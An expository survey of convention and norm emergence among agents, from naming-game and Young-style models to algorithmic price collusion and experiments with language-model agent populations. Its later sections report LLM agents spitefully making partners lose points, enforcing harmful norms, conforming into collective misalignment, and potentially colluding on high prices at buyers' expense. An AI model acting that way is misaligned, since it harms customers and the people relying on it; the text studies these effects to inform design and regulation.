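Agents can also invent the options themselves. *In-Depth Analysis of the Naming Game Dynamics* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels, 2008) studies a population that has to agree on a name for an object. In each round, one random agent speaks and another listens. The speaker randomly picks one of the names it knows, or makes one up if it knows none. If the listener already knows the name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds the name to its list.

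A population of 1,000 agents starts by inventing about 500 names. For a long time almost every conversation fails, and the agents' lists of names get longer. The lists also overlap more and more, until the success rate suddenly rises and the names disappear one after another. At the end, every agent knows the same single name. Researchers have since had language models play this game.

The number of conversations needed to reach a convention grows as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents. A population ten times as large needs about 32 times as many conversations, or about three times as many per agent. When memory use peaks, each agent has to remember a number of names proportional to √N. The success rate gives little warning until shortly before a convention takes over, which makes it harder to intervene in time.

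### Which convention wins

The population's starting point often determines which convention emerges. *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms*, by Brooks, Iba and Sen, describes a model in which each agent drives on the right with some probability. After each meeting, the agent moves that probability a small step towards what its partner just did. If the average probability is 0.55, both agents drive on the right in about 30 per cent of meetings and on the left in about 20 per cent. In the remaining meetings they choose different sides, and one agent's step up cancels the other's step down, so the average tends to rise.

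Brooks and colleagues prove that the population always ends up entirely on one side. They also ran 100,000 simulations for each starting average, and the side that started ahead usually won. With fixed-size steps, the side that started behind had at least a 1 per cent chance of winning only if the average started between about 0.4 and 0.6. When undecided agents took smaller steps than decided ones, this range shrank to between 0.49 and 0.51.

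It hardly matters whether left or right wins. The outcome matters more in the following game, where the table gives an agent's own payoff:

| Own choice | Other plays A | Other plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 3 | 3 |

The agents would do best if they all played A. But A gives an agent 4 only if the other agent also plays A, and 0 otherwise, while B always gives 3. If a share q of the others play A, then A averages 4q, so it does better than B only when q is above 75 per cent. Everyone playing A and everyone playing B are both conventions, and agents that always chose the best reply to the others would never leave either one.

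In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) modelled agents who usually choose the best reply to what they know of past play but occasionally make mistakes. He proved that if mistakes are rare enough, the population typically spends almost all its time at one convention in the long run. Kandori, Mailath and Rob reached a similar result in the same year, with a population that shifts towards whichever action has been more successful. A convention is called stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends at it does not fall to zero as mistakes become ever rarer.

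Suppose 21 agents play this game. Each chooses the better reply to what the other 20 did in the previous period, keeps its current action if A and B are equally good, and makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time. If everyone is playing A, six simultaneous mistakes are enough to end the convention, because the other 15 agents each see only 14 of 20 (70 per cent) playing A and switch to B. If everyone is playing B, a return to A takes 16 simultaneous mistakes. Six mistakes coincide about once in 21 million periods, and 16 about once in 5 × 10²⁷. The population therefore spends practically all its time at B, the stable convention, where each agent earns 3 instead of 4.

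With the same numbers, a population that started at A would stay there for about 21 million periods, and a larger one would stay much longer. Over any realistic period, the starting point may therefore matter more than stochastic stability. The wait can be shorter if agents only deal with their neighbours, because a few mistakes can tip one neighbourhood, which then tips the next. *The Explanation of Social Conventions by Melioration Learning* (Zschache, 2017) reports that Young later found that the speed of change in close-knit networks doesn't depend on population size.

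Zschache's own agents are not told the payoffs or what the others did. They pick an action at random 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise choose the one with the highest average reward so far. This is a simple form of Q-learning that ignores future rewards. In simulations of 1,000 groups of 50 agents, the groups settled on the risk-dominant convention, even when the other one paid everybody more. Roughly, an action is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to take either action. In the game above, B is risk-dominant because it pays 3, against an average of 2 for A.

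Pairs of agents that only played each other were less predictable. Among 50,000 pairs, many settled on a convention that neither was risk-dominant nor had the highest payoff. A result about large populations may therefore be a poor guide to a market with two sellers. Zschache also notes that people in experiments tended to reach the convention with the highest payoff even when it was riskier, but these participants knew the payoffs and had information about other people's choices.

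In *Emergence of Norms Through Social Learning*, Sen and Airiau also let agents learn from encounters with many members of a society. In *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008) distinguish this "social learning" from learning against the same opponent every time. Sen and Airiau consider emergent norms typically more self-enforcing than social laws, which need enforcement from above. That may be so, but B is also self-enforcing, and everyone would be better off without it.

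Conventions that emerge can be efficient. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, proves that if agents get nothing unless they match, the stable conventions are efficient and roughly fair. Efficient means that no other convention would give every group more. In his example, men and women have to agree on who owns the property in a marriage. Joint ownership is worth 3 to each partner, while sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other.

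If the convention is that men own everything, a woman does better to propose joint ownership once more than a quarter of men would agree to it, because her expected payoffs are equal at one quarter (3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4). If the convention is joint ownership, a man does better to propose sole ownership only once more than three-eighths of women would accept it. It takes fewer mistakes to overturn the unequal convention, so joint ownership prevails in the long run. This theorem doesn't cover the game with A and B, because an agent who chooses B gets 3 even if the agents don't match.

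### Steering a population with a few fixed agents

Someone who wants a particular convention can add a committed minority of agents that never change their behavior, instead of waiting for mistakes to produce it. Franks and colleagues found in 2012 that a small number of such "influencer" agents can determine the convention of a large society, according to *Establishing Norms with Metanorms in Distributed Computational Systems* by Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues.

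The model by Brooks and colleagues helps explain this. In it, an agent steps towards whatever its partner did, so every meeting with an agent that always drives on the right moves it to the right. Suppose 4 out of 100 agents always drive on the right and the other 96 are undecided. An undecided agent's partner then drives on the right about 52 per cent of the time, so the population tends to drift to the right.

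The four fixed agents also lower the tipping point. Without them, the ordinary agents tend to drift left whenever their average probability of driving on the right is below 50 per cent. With four fixed agents, that threshold falls to about 48 per cent, and with 20 it falls to 37.5 per cent. But once everyone else has settled on the left, the fixed agents have to make up about half the population before agents that learn in this way start to drift towards them.

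Brooks and colleagues tried a milder version, in which a minority of the 100 agents began with a strong preference but could still learn, while the majority leaned slightly the other way, so that the average preference was exactly 0.5. The size of the minority significantly affected which side won and how long it took.

A regulator could use fixed agents to protect a harmless convention, but a seller could use them equally well to establish a harmful one, and would have an advantage if it moved first.

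### Norms that agents enforce on each other

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Axelrod simulated how a norm might survive without a central authority when agents gain by breaking it.

Each of his agents has two traits. Boldness is how much risk of being seen the agent accepts. An agent with a boldness of 0.5 breaks the norm whenever the chance that others will see it is below 50 per cent. Breaking the norm gives the agent a payoff of 3 and hurts the other agents. Vengefulness is the probability that an agent punishes a violation it sees. More successful strategies become more common in the next generation, with occasional random mutations.

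Punishing a violation also hurts the punisher, so an agent does better if it leaves punishment to others. But if all the agents do that, vengefulness dies out and agents gain from violations again. Axelrod's solution was the metanorm, a willingness to punish agents who fail to punish a violation. Agents then have a reason to punish even if they gain nothing from it directly.

In *Evolution of Norms*, Matthews (2015) describes Axelrod's results and rebuilds his model. Without metanorms, the population ends up with either very low boldness or everyone breaking the norm, though the second outcome was rare in Matthews's runs. With metanorms, the agents become highly vengeful more quickly and predictably. In the longer simulations of *An analysis of norm emergence in Axelrod's model*, however, norms could collapse, and both the mutation rate and the exact way agents reproduced made a significant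 difference.

Mahmoud and colleagues object that Axelrod's agents can access each other's private strategies and know about every violation and punishment, which is unrealistic in an electronic market. They let agents learn from experience rather than copy others, and they restrict when agents can punish someone for not punishing.

Peaceful behaviour can also emerge without punishment if the gain from stealing isn't too large. In *Ali Baba and the Thief, Convention Emergence in Games* (2017), 100 agents, half of whom start as thieves, play against their neighbours in a network. When two peaceful agents play, each keeps 1,000. A thief takes an amount d from a peaceful agent, and two thieves end up with nothing. After each round, every agent copies its most successful neighbour, unless it did better itself.

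On a grid where most agents have eight neighbours, everyone became peaceful in every run when d was 420 or less, in 60 to 79 per cent of runs when d was between 440 and 480, and in no runs when d was 500 or more. At 500, a thief surrounded by three thieves and five peaceful agents earns an average of 937.5. A peaceful agent next to it can earn no more than that, so the thief has no better neighbour to copy and pockets of thieves survive. The threshold also depends on the network: it was about 660 on a ring, but only about 260 on a small-world network, where a few steps connect most pairs of agents.

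### Planning, unequal power and outsiders

The peace among these agents depends on their simplicity. If d is 400, an agent could earn 1,400 by robbing a peaceful neighbour, but once everyone is peaceful there is no thief left to copy. An agent that planned ahead would notice the opportunity. HCR agents are vulnerable in the same way. One that has earned 30 by cooperating and nothing by defecting loses 3 each time a partner defects, so it keeps cooperating through ten defections and switches only after the eleventh. A planner could exploit this repeatedly. But a planner that expected retaliation might decide to cooperate, which none of these learning rules allows for.

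Most of the models also treat all agents as equals. Shoham and Tennenholtz consider only symmetric games, and in Young's marriage example both sides make mistakes at random and equally often. Fairness is harder to guarantee when people challenge a convention on purpose. An unequal and inefficient convention can then be stochastically stable and last for a long time if a small elite faces a large lower class. In simulations, metanorms have also failed when one group had more power than another, unless the agents had a further layer of sanctions.

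Like the theory of social laws, these models leave out people who don't play the game but are harmed by its conventions. Shoham and Tennenholtz count a trial as a success when enough agents agree, and Young measures efficiency by the players' payoffs. If cooperating means charging a high price, the HCR theorem for the prisoner's dilemma describes sellers that learn to overcharge. The models also pair agents at random from a large population, whereas real sellers face the same few rivals every day and can respond to what each one charged the day before.

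## Why high prices can be a stable convention among sellers

Two sellers in the standard duopoly who can charge either the monopoly price or the competitive price are playing the cooperation game. The table gives their profits per hundred potential customers:

| | High price (1.925) | Low price (1.473) |
|---|---|---|
| **High price (1.925)** | 33.7, 33.7 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| **Low price (1.473)** | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

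Each seller earns more at the low price, whatever the other charges. But both earn more if they cooperate by keeping prices high than if they both charge the low price.

In the cooperation game, "always cooperate" is the only convention that meets Shoham and Tennenholtz's test of rationality, because it raises the payoff an agent can guarantee itself from −2 to 1. A convention of high prices would likewise raise that payoff in the duopoly, from 22.3 to 33.7. If a central authority enforced that convention, the sellers would have a legally enforceable cartel.

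The loss falls on the buyers. Economists measure buyers' benefit by consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to them and what they pay. With the duopoly's demand formula, consumer surplus per hundred potential customers is 25 × ln(2e^((2 − p)/0.25) + 1) when both firms charge p. It falls from 71.5 at the competitive price to 32.7 at the monopoly price, so buyers lose 38.8 while the two sellers together gain only 22.9. The remaining 15.9 is lost to both sides because some customers stop buying.

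### How repetition replaces the authority

Tacitly colluding sellers cannot enforce a high price in court, but they can sustain it because they compete repeatedly. Under the folk theorem, as summarised in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024), any pair of prices that gives both sellers at least their competitive profit can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The sellers must be patient enough, and the game must have no known last period. In a known last period, both sellers would undercut because they would have no future profits to lose. Expecting this, they would also undercut in the period before, and so on back to the first.

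The simplest way to sustain a high price is a trigger strategy, which *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses in its model. Each seller starts at the high price and stays there as long as both charged it in the previous period. If either charges anything else, both switch to the competitive price for good.

Whether this works depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a seller puts on profit one period later. If δ is 0.9, a profit of 100 in the next period is worth 90 now. Let M be a seller's profit per period when both charge the monopoly price, N its profit when both charge the competitive price, and D its profit in the one period when it undercuts. A seller that keeps to the high price earns

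M + δM + δ²M + … = M/(1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts earns D once and N in every later period, which is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

δ ≥ (D − M)/(D − N)

In the duopoly, M is 33.75 and N is 22.30. The best undercut is not the competitive price but about 1.66, at which the seller serves 62 per cent of potential customers and earns 41.17. The threshold is therefore

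(41.17 − 33.75)/(41.17 − 22.30) = 7.42/18.87 ≈ 0.39

Whether sellers keep a high price depends on the discount factor δ, the weight they give to the next period's profit relative to this period's. If δ is 0.5, cooperating is worth 67.5 to a seller and undercutting is worth 63.5, so sellers keep the price high. If δ falls to 0.3, undercutting is worth more than cooperating, 50.7 compared with 48.2, so sellers abandon the high price.

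A threshold of 0.39 for δ is low. Ivaldi and colleagues note that if sellers can borrow freely and face no risk, δ equals 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. A δ of 0.39 therefore corresponds to an interest rate of about 154 per cent per period. A program that changes its prices every day would fall below the threshold only if it discounted future profits extremely heavily, or if the market was expected to disappear almost at once.

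Sellers that are too impatient to sustain the monopoly price can still sustain a lower one. At a price of 1.73, each seller earns 31.20 and could earn 33.43 by undercutting, so the threshold is only about 0.20. When products are identical, a lower price doesn't reduce the threshold. Two sellers split the profit while they cooperate, and one that undercuts takes all of it once and then earns nothing, so the threshold is 1/2 at every price above cost. For n sellers it is 1 − 1/n, which rises with n because each seller has a smaller share to lose and more customers to gain by undercutting.

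The threat also has to be credible. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation must hurt the undercutter enough to deter it, and the other firms must want to carry it out when the time comes. A return to the competitive price meets the second condition because neither seller can then gain by charging something else. A harsher price war can deter more, but firms need a long-term reason to accept the losses. Retaliation can also target a single rival. In the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with one rival's ships.

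Both sellers must meet the condition, so one patient seller cannot keep the price high alone. If one seller has a δ of 0.9 and the other has a δ of 0.3, the second will undercut the monopoly price. Keppo and colleagues show in their model that such differences in patience shrink the set of collusive equilibria.

### Which equilibrium the sellers reach

A high price backed by a trigger strategy is only one convention the sellers could adopt. They could also use the same strategy with a price of 1.73, or charge the competitive price in every period. The folk theorem covers all of these and gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call it "an existence theory, not a selection theory". Ivaldi and colleagues similarly wrote in their report to the European Commission that economics offered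 little guidance on whether a given industry would settle on a collusive equilibrium.

The theorem is therefore weak evidence that pricing programs will collude. Programs that learn from experience change their prices according to a learning rule, rather than calculating discounted profits and choosing a strategy from a list. The rule and the starting point determine the outcome. Shoham and Tennenholtz's HCR agents, for example, learn to cooperate without threatening each other. For some learning rules, which researchers classify by regret, they can prove which prices are possible.

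### Two kinds of regret

A seller's regret is how much more it would have earned by changing its past prices according to a fixed rule, if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. External regret compares its profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Swap regret makes the same comparison with the best replacement for each price it charged, for example 9 every time it charged 10, and 5 every time it charged 6. A learner has no regret of a given kind if its average regret of that kind shrinks to zero as the number of periods grows, however its rivals behave.

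The two measures can give different results. Suppose two sellers face two customers a day, who buy from the cheaper seller and will each pay up to 10. If the prices are equal, each seller gets one customer. Prices are whole numbers, the goods cost nothing to make, and both sellers repeat the same four-day cycle of prices.

| Day | Price both charge | One seller's profit | Its profit at a constant price of 3 | Its profit if it had charged 1 less |
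|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| **2** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| **3** | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| **4** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | | 23 | 21 | 38 |

The best constant price, 3, earns less than the cycle, so neither seller has external regret. But each has large swap regret, because it could have earned 38 by undercutting every price by 1. Hartline (2026) explains the difference intuitively in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*. A learner that varies its actions reveals information about when varying them is beneficial, and having no swap regret means it has fully used that information. Here, a seller that charges 10 only on days when its rival also charges 10 could have charged 9 on those days.

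*Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (Maiti, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of winner-takes-all market, with prices on a grid of equal steps and demand that never rises with price. It proves that if two sellers with the same costs both have no swap regret, neither can earn more on average than it would by serving the whole market at one price step above cost. In the example, this limit is 2 a day, while the cycle earns 5.75.

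The highest price that two sellers regularly charge can't last. A seller charging it at best matches its rival's price and otherwise sells nothing, so it would do better by charging less. Once both sellers have dropped that price, the same reasoning applies to the next highest, and so on until prices are within a step or two of cost.

Learners that only avoid external regret can earn more. Maiti and colleagues prove that, for any such demand, some pair of these learners can each earn at least 1/(4e²) of the monopoly profit, or about 3 per cent. For several common demand functions, they calculate that the highest possible share is near 1/e, or 37 per cent. The most that such learners can earn together falls exponentially as the number of sellers grows, and in the calculations it was negligible with more than five sellers.

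This result also shows only what can happen, and two particular learners with no external regret may never fall into a profitable cycle. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose a price that has done clearly worse than another so far. Many standard algorithms are of this type, and most of the standard learners that Bichler and colleagues simulated also ended up with prices near cost. But the proof guarantees competitive prices only after a number of rounds that grows with k^(3k), where k is the number of possible prices. For 20 prices, that factor alone is about 10⁷⁸.

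A regulator could require sellers to use algorithms with no swap regret. Hartline describes a method that turns any learner with no external regret into one with no swap regret by running a separate copy of it for each possible action. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) defines non-collusive pricing as pricing with no swap regret, which would let a regulator audit sellers by their regret. But the guarantee for two sellers holds only if both comply. Maiti and colleagues show that prices can stay high when one seller has no swap regret and the other is guaranteed only to have no external regret.

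### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues go further by allowing the second seller to price without learning. The first seller uses any no-regret learning algorithm, and the second then chooses how to price. The paper proves that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, prices end up well above the competitive level and both sellers profit.

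Suppose that the goods cost nothing to make, customers will pay up to 1, and the second seller draws its price at random between 0 and 1 every day. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so the learner settles at about that price. It earns 0.25 a day, the random seller earns 0.125, and customers pay 0.375 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

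The second seller can do much better by drawing its prices from a carefully chosen distribution. When Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distribution for a grid of 100 prices, the learner earned the same at every price from 0.36 to 0.98, and a tiny adjustment drew it to 0.98. The second seller then made most of its sales below that price. Each seller earned about 0.37, and customers paid about 0.74 on average.

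If the learner also has no swap regret, the two algorithms form an approximate Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller could gain more than a vanishing amount per period by switching to any other algorithm. This result challenges the view of Calvano and colleagues that high prices without a reward-and-punishment scheme come from a failure to optimise. Here both sellers are optimising, and the second cannot punish because it never reacts.

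Something in this market may work like a threat. On any given day, the second seller could take more customers by charging just under 0.98, but it gains nothing from doing so permanently because the learner would lower its price too. That response deters undercutting, although nobody programmed it as a punishment.

The result also rests on strong assumptions. It assumes two sellers who see the probabilities with which each other's prices are chosen, as well as the prices themselves. Total demand is fixed, unlike in the standard duopoly, so high prices never drive customers out of the market. The theorem extends to a logit market if customers are sensitive enough to price differences, but they still cannot choose to buy nothing.

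The second seller in this equilibrium has swap regret, since it could have undercut the learner's actual prices, so *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* would not count it as competitive. Its follow-up, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), argues that an audit would catch this seller, and that the example only confirms that both sellers need to have no swap regret. This answer works if the regulator can audit every seller. But one seller voluntarily adopting a compliant algorithm does not make the market competitive, and that seller may profit from a rival that does not comply.

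### Where a rule can intervene

These results suggest that a designed rule can act on what agents see, how they learn, what they earn or who takes part.

Hiding prices is the least certain of these measures to work. If a seller could respond to an undercut only after two periods, the undercutter would earn 41.17 twice and the threshold would rise from 0.39 to √0.39, or about 0.63, which is still well below a δ of 0.99. A seller can also notice an undercut from its own sales, which in the duopoly drop from 36 to 22 per hundred potential customers. Hiding prices may still help when demand is noisy, or when a learning rule relies on its rival's prices to find the high-price convention. In the model by Keppo and colleagues, sellers also need more patience to collude if one has poorer market data, because that seller cannot reliably detect undercutting.

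A rule about how sellers' programs learn could require no swap regret, but one exempt seller may be enough to defeat it. A rule that changes what sellers earn does not depend on how the programs work. Each seller in the duopoly gains 33.75 − 22.30 = 11.45 per period from charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive price. If each expects to pay more than 11.45 in penalties for every period of high prices, the competitive price becomes the more profitable convention. The regulator then has to know the competitive price and detect departures from it often enough to keep the expected penalty above that gain.

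A high price lasts only if every seller that could undercut it chooses not to. In a winner-takes-all market, a single seller committed to a price just above cost takes all the customers, provided it can serve them. Maiti and colleagues prove that in a market of three or more sellers, two with no swap regret are enough to bring profits down, even if all the others guarantee only no external regret. Mergers make high prices easier to sustain. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, three sellers of identical goods with a discount factor δ of about 0.6 have to price at cost, but two can hold the monopoly price.

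## Experiments with populations of language-model agents

The models of emergence and the folk theorem do not predict which convention a particular group of agents will adopt. Researchers have begun to find out by letting language models interact. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies in writing to written instructions. Unlike Shoham and Tennenholtz, these researchers do not write an update rule for their agents. They describe a situation in a prompt, the model replies with a choice, and the next prompt reports the outcome.

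### The naming game with language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had 24 copies of one model play a version of the naming game. In each meeting, two agents chosen at random each pick a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds with one partner, instructs the agent to maximise its own points, and lists its last five meetings with both choices and the result. It never mentions a population, so no agent has a reason to aim for agreement across the group. The researchers shuffled the list every time so that no letter would be favoured because of its position.

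They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Populations of every model eventually agreed on a letter, and all except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by population round 15. If a round has as many meetings as there are agents, as in the group's later work, 15 rounds is about 360 meetings, or 30 per agent. Populations of 200 agents took a similar number of rounds.

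The agents' behaviour was mostly simple. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent repeated its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a successful first meeting. If the first meeting failed, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3 per cent of the time. But Ashery and colleagues also report that agents sometimes treated their partner as an opponent and accepted a loss to make that partner lose points.

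### A bias that single agents do not show

If the agents have no preference between Q and M, each letter should win in about half of the populations. Llama 3.1 seemed to have no preference, choosing M 5,079 times in 10,000 trials without any history, yet all 40 of its populations settled on M. Llama 3 chose Q slightly more often in single trials, but all 40 of its populations also settled on M. With Llama 2, M won in 36 of 40 populations. The evidence that Claude populations favor M is weaker, because M won in only 26 of 40, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

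The bias comes from the way agents respond to their histories. A Llama 3.1 agent that has played M against a partner's Q, then Q against a partner's M, chooses M next 85 per cent of the time. An agent with the same history but the letters swapped chooses Q only 45 per cent of the time. The two figures would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Such differences raise the share of agents that choose M in their third meeting to 56 per cent. Agents then succeed with M more often, which leads them to choose it again.

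Testing a single agent before it has interacted with other agents cannot reveal this bias, but testing it with a range of invented histories could, at least when there are few options and memories are short.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also started populations in full agreement on one letter and introduced agents that always played the other. The table gives the smallest committed minority that got everyone else to switch.

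| Model | Population | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3** | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| **Llama 3.1** | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| **Llama 2** | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Similar experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25 per cent. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents at all.

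According to game theory, the single agent committed to M should not have overturned the Q convention among 48 Llama 3 agents. An ordinary agent meets the committed one in only about 2 per cent of its meetings, so it earns about 97 points per meeting on average by sticking with Q and would lose about 47 if it were the only ordinary agent to switch to M. A convention can therefore be a Nash equilibrium and still collapse among language models, because they do not reliably choose the option with the higher expected payoff.

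This fragility could help remove a harmful convention, but only if the models' bias favours the alternative. Otherwise, removing it may take a group as large as two-thirds of the population. The thresholds also depend on the time allowed. For every model except Llama 3, a change counted only if it happened within 30 population rounds, so a smaller group might succeed given more time.

### Whether the models already knew the game

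Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously, because the models' training data probably includes research on coordination games and the agents may only be reproducing its findings. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory it resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. The models were worse at predicting that the whole group would converge, though many did. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code limits an agent to the matched word after a success, which would make repetition trivial.

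*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), by the original team, argues that such knowledge would not produce agreement across a population. When the team asked models whether they were playing against one partner or a whole population, the models always answered one partner. The models also recommended sticking to the first successful letter for good, but agents that did this would keep the group divided, because different pairs succeed with different letters. An agent following a memorised script would also not give up an established letter when a committed minority appeared.

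The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping points, since Llama 3.1 could not have learnt from published research that M should beat Q. It is less convincing about agreement itself, because a group will tend to converge if its members repeat what works and copy their partner after a failure. The models could have learnt that habit from their training data without any reasoning about populations.

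The dispute matters little to a designer, because deployed agents have the same training. It matters more for judging whether the results apply to other games. Flint Ashery and colleagues chose a game with no correct answer partly to limit the influence of prior knowledge. In informal tests with the ultimatum game, a well-known bargaining game, most models' responses cited published research as the basis for their choices. Pricing games may have the same problem, because textbooks explain what competitors and cartels charge.

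### Larger groups

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "her" and "his". They calculated how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history. They then simulated agents with these probabilities so they could study groups too large to run with the models themselves.

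In groups of 24, interaction strengthened some individual preferences, reversed others and created some where none existed. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". The four models had almost the same individual tendencies for "her" and "his", but populations of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while those of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

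Chance mattered less as the groups grew. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few lucky early matches can decide the result in a small group, but in a large one they average out, and a slight bias in the agents' responses determines the result.

This makes emergent conventions more predictable than the theory of arbitrary conventions would suggest. Flint and colleagues derive equations that predict which convention will win in an infinitely large population, so a designer could in principle detect a bad convention before deployment and change the model or the wording. But a trial with a few agents might suggest the wrong convention. The method also works only if all agents run the same model and the designer knows the options in advance.

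Large groups do not seem to protect against harmful majorities either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests with three models, in which groups of 20 to 500 agents chose between two opinions. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while the agents' own preference for one opinion tended to weaken. Larger groups are therefore probably at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as smaller ones.

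### How networks and memory affect agreement

In practice, an agent usually deals with only some of the others. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on eight fixed networks in which each agent could meet only three neighbours. Four of the networks are "decentralized", with short paths between all the agents, and four are "centralized", with longer paths and agents that tend to be clustered. The agents chose among ten letters for the usual payoffs and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 meetings, or about 200 per agent.

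Within about 200 meetings, half the runs were down to three or fewer letters, but only a minority had reached a single letter. The table shows how long runs took to settle. A run has settled when the number of letters in use stops falling, whether at one letter or several.

| Network | Meetings remembered | Meetings until settled | Pairs that matched at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decentralized** | 2 | 419 | 99.6% |
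| **Decentralized** | 10 | 615 | 85.2% |
| **Centralized** | 2 | 926 | 94.2% |
| **Centralized** | 10 | 190 | 89.1% |

A longer memory made decentralized networks settle more slowly and centralized ones much faster. Agents in a cluster keep meeting the same partners, so if they remember many meetings, they quickly reinforce each other's choice of letter, and different clusters keep different letters. The agents that connect clusters do worst because they receive conflicting signals. In both kinds of network, more letters survived when agents had longer memories.

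A designer who wants everyone to share one standard should therefore combine short memories with short paths. A designer worried about a harmful convention might prefer long memories and long paths, to keep it within one cluster. That would do little to prevent collusion, because sellers only have to coordinate with their direct rivals, and neighbours matched most of the time even in divided networks.

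The agents' choices followed their partners' recent behaviour more closely than their own past payoffs. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that what agents know about each other matters more in coordination settings than how they are rewarded. But the payoffs were the same in every run, so the experiment could not test the effect of changing them. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also gave 240 of the agents' histories to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and these models made the same choice as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models make similar single decisions, but Ashery and colleagues found that small differences in agents' responses can determine which convention wins.

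### Cooperation when interests conflict

Agents in the naming game gain nothing by holding out against the group, but agents in a donor game can, because each decides how much to give to others. A gift typically benefits the recipient more than it sets back the giver. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve agents running the same model play this game for twelve rounds. Each agent writes its strategy in one sentence. The better-performing half then survive, and new agents read the survivors' advice and scores before writing their own strategies.

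In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, cooperation rose over ten generations among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among GPT-4o agents, while runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. When agents could punish each other at a cost, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, but Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. Outcomes also differed between runs of the same model. A designer who relied on emergent norms would have seen cooperation rise or fall depending on which model the agents ran. If the agents were competing sellers, their cooperation could be collusion, so the most cooperative model might be the worst for customers.

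Agents can even enforce the wrong norm. Anagnou and Salge report that language models in an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues developed Axelrod's metanorms, punishing agents that failed to punish cheats. But when Horiguchi's team told agents to be very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and agents that punished cheating were punished. The team thinks the other agents saw such punishment as "behavior that disrupted order".

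In a public goods game run by Piedrahita and colleagues, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series cooperated far less than some conventional language models, so more capable reasoning doesn't guarantee cooperation. This fits the worry that agents who plan ahead will notice what they could gain by defecting.

*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) tests what sustains cooperation by adding possible causes to a public goods game one at a time. Each member of a group of four receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a common pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four. If everybody contributes everything, each agent ends up with 16 tokens. But an agent gets back only 0.4 of each token it contributes, so one that keeps its 10 while the others give everything ends up with 22.

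The researchers ran 12 agents for 20 rounds with each of four small models. In some runs, agents could talk before they chose. In others, they rated each other, and the ratings influenced who played with whom. The researchers also tried asking each agent privately, after every round, what others typically contributed and what one ought to contribute.

These questions were the only addition that raised contributions in all four models, by between 0.6 and 1.4 tokens. Adding discussion or partner choice to the questions had little consistent effect on contributions, but discussion did bring the agents' expectations closer together. The standard deviation of their estimates of a typical contribution fell from 0.85 tokens to 0.10 with discussion, and from 0.74 to 0.32 when agents only answered the questions.

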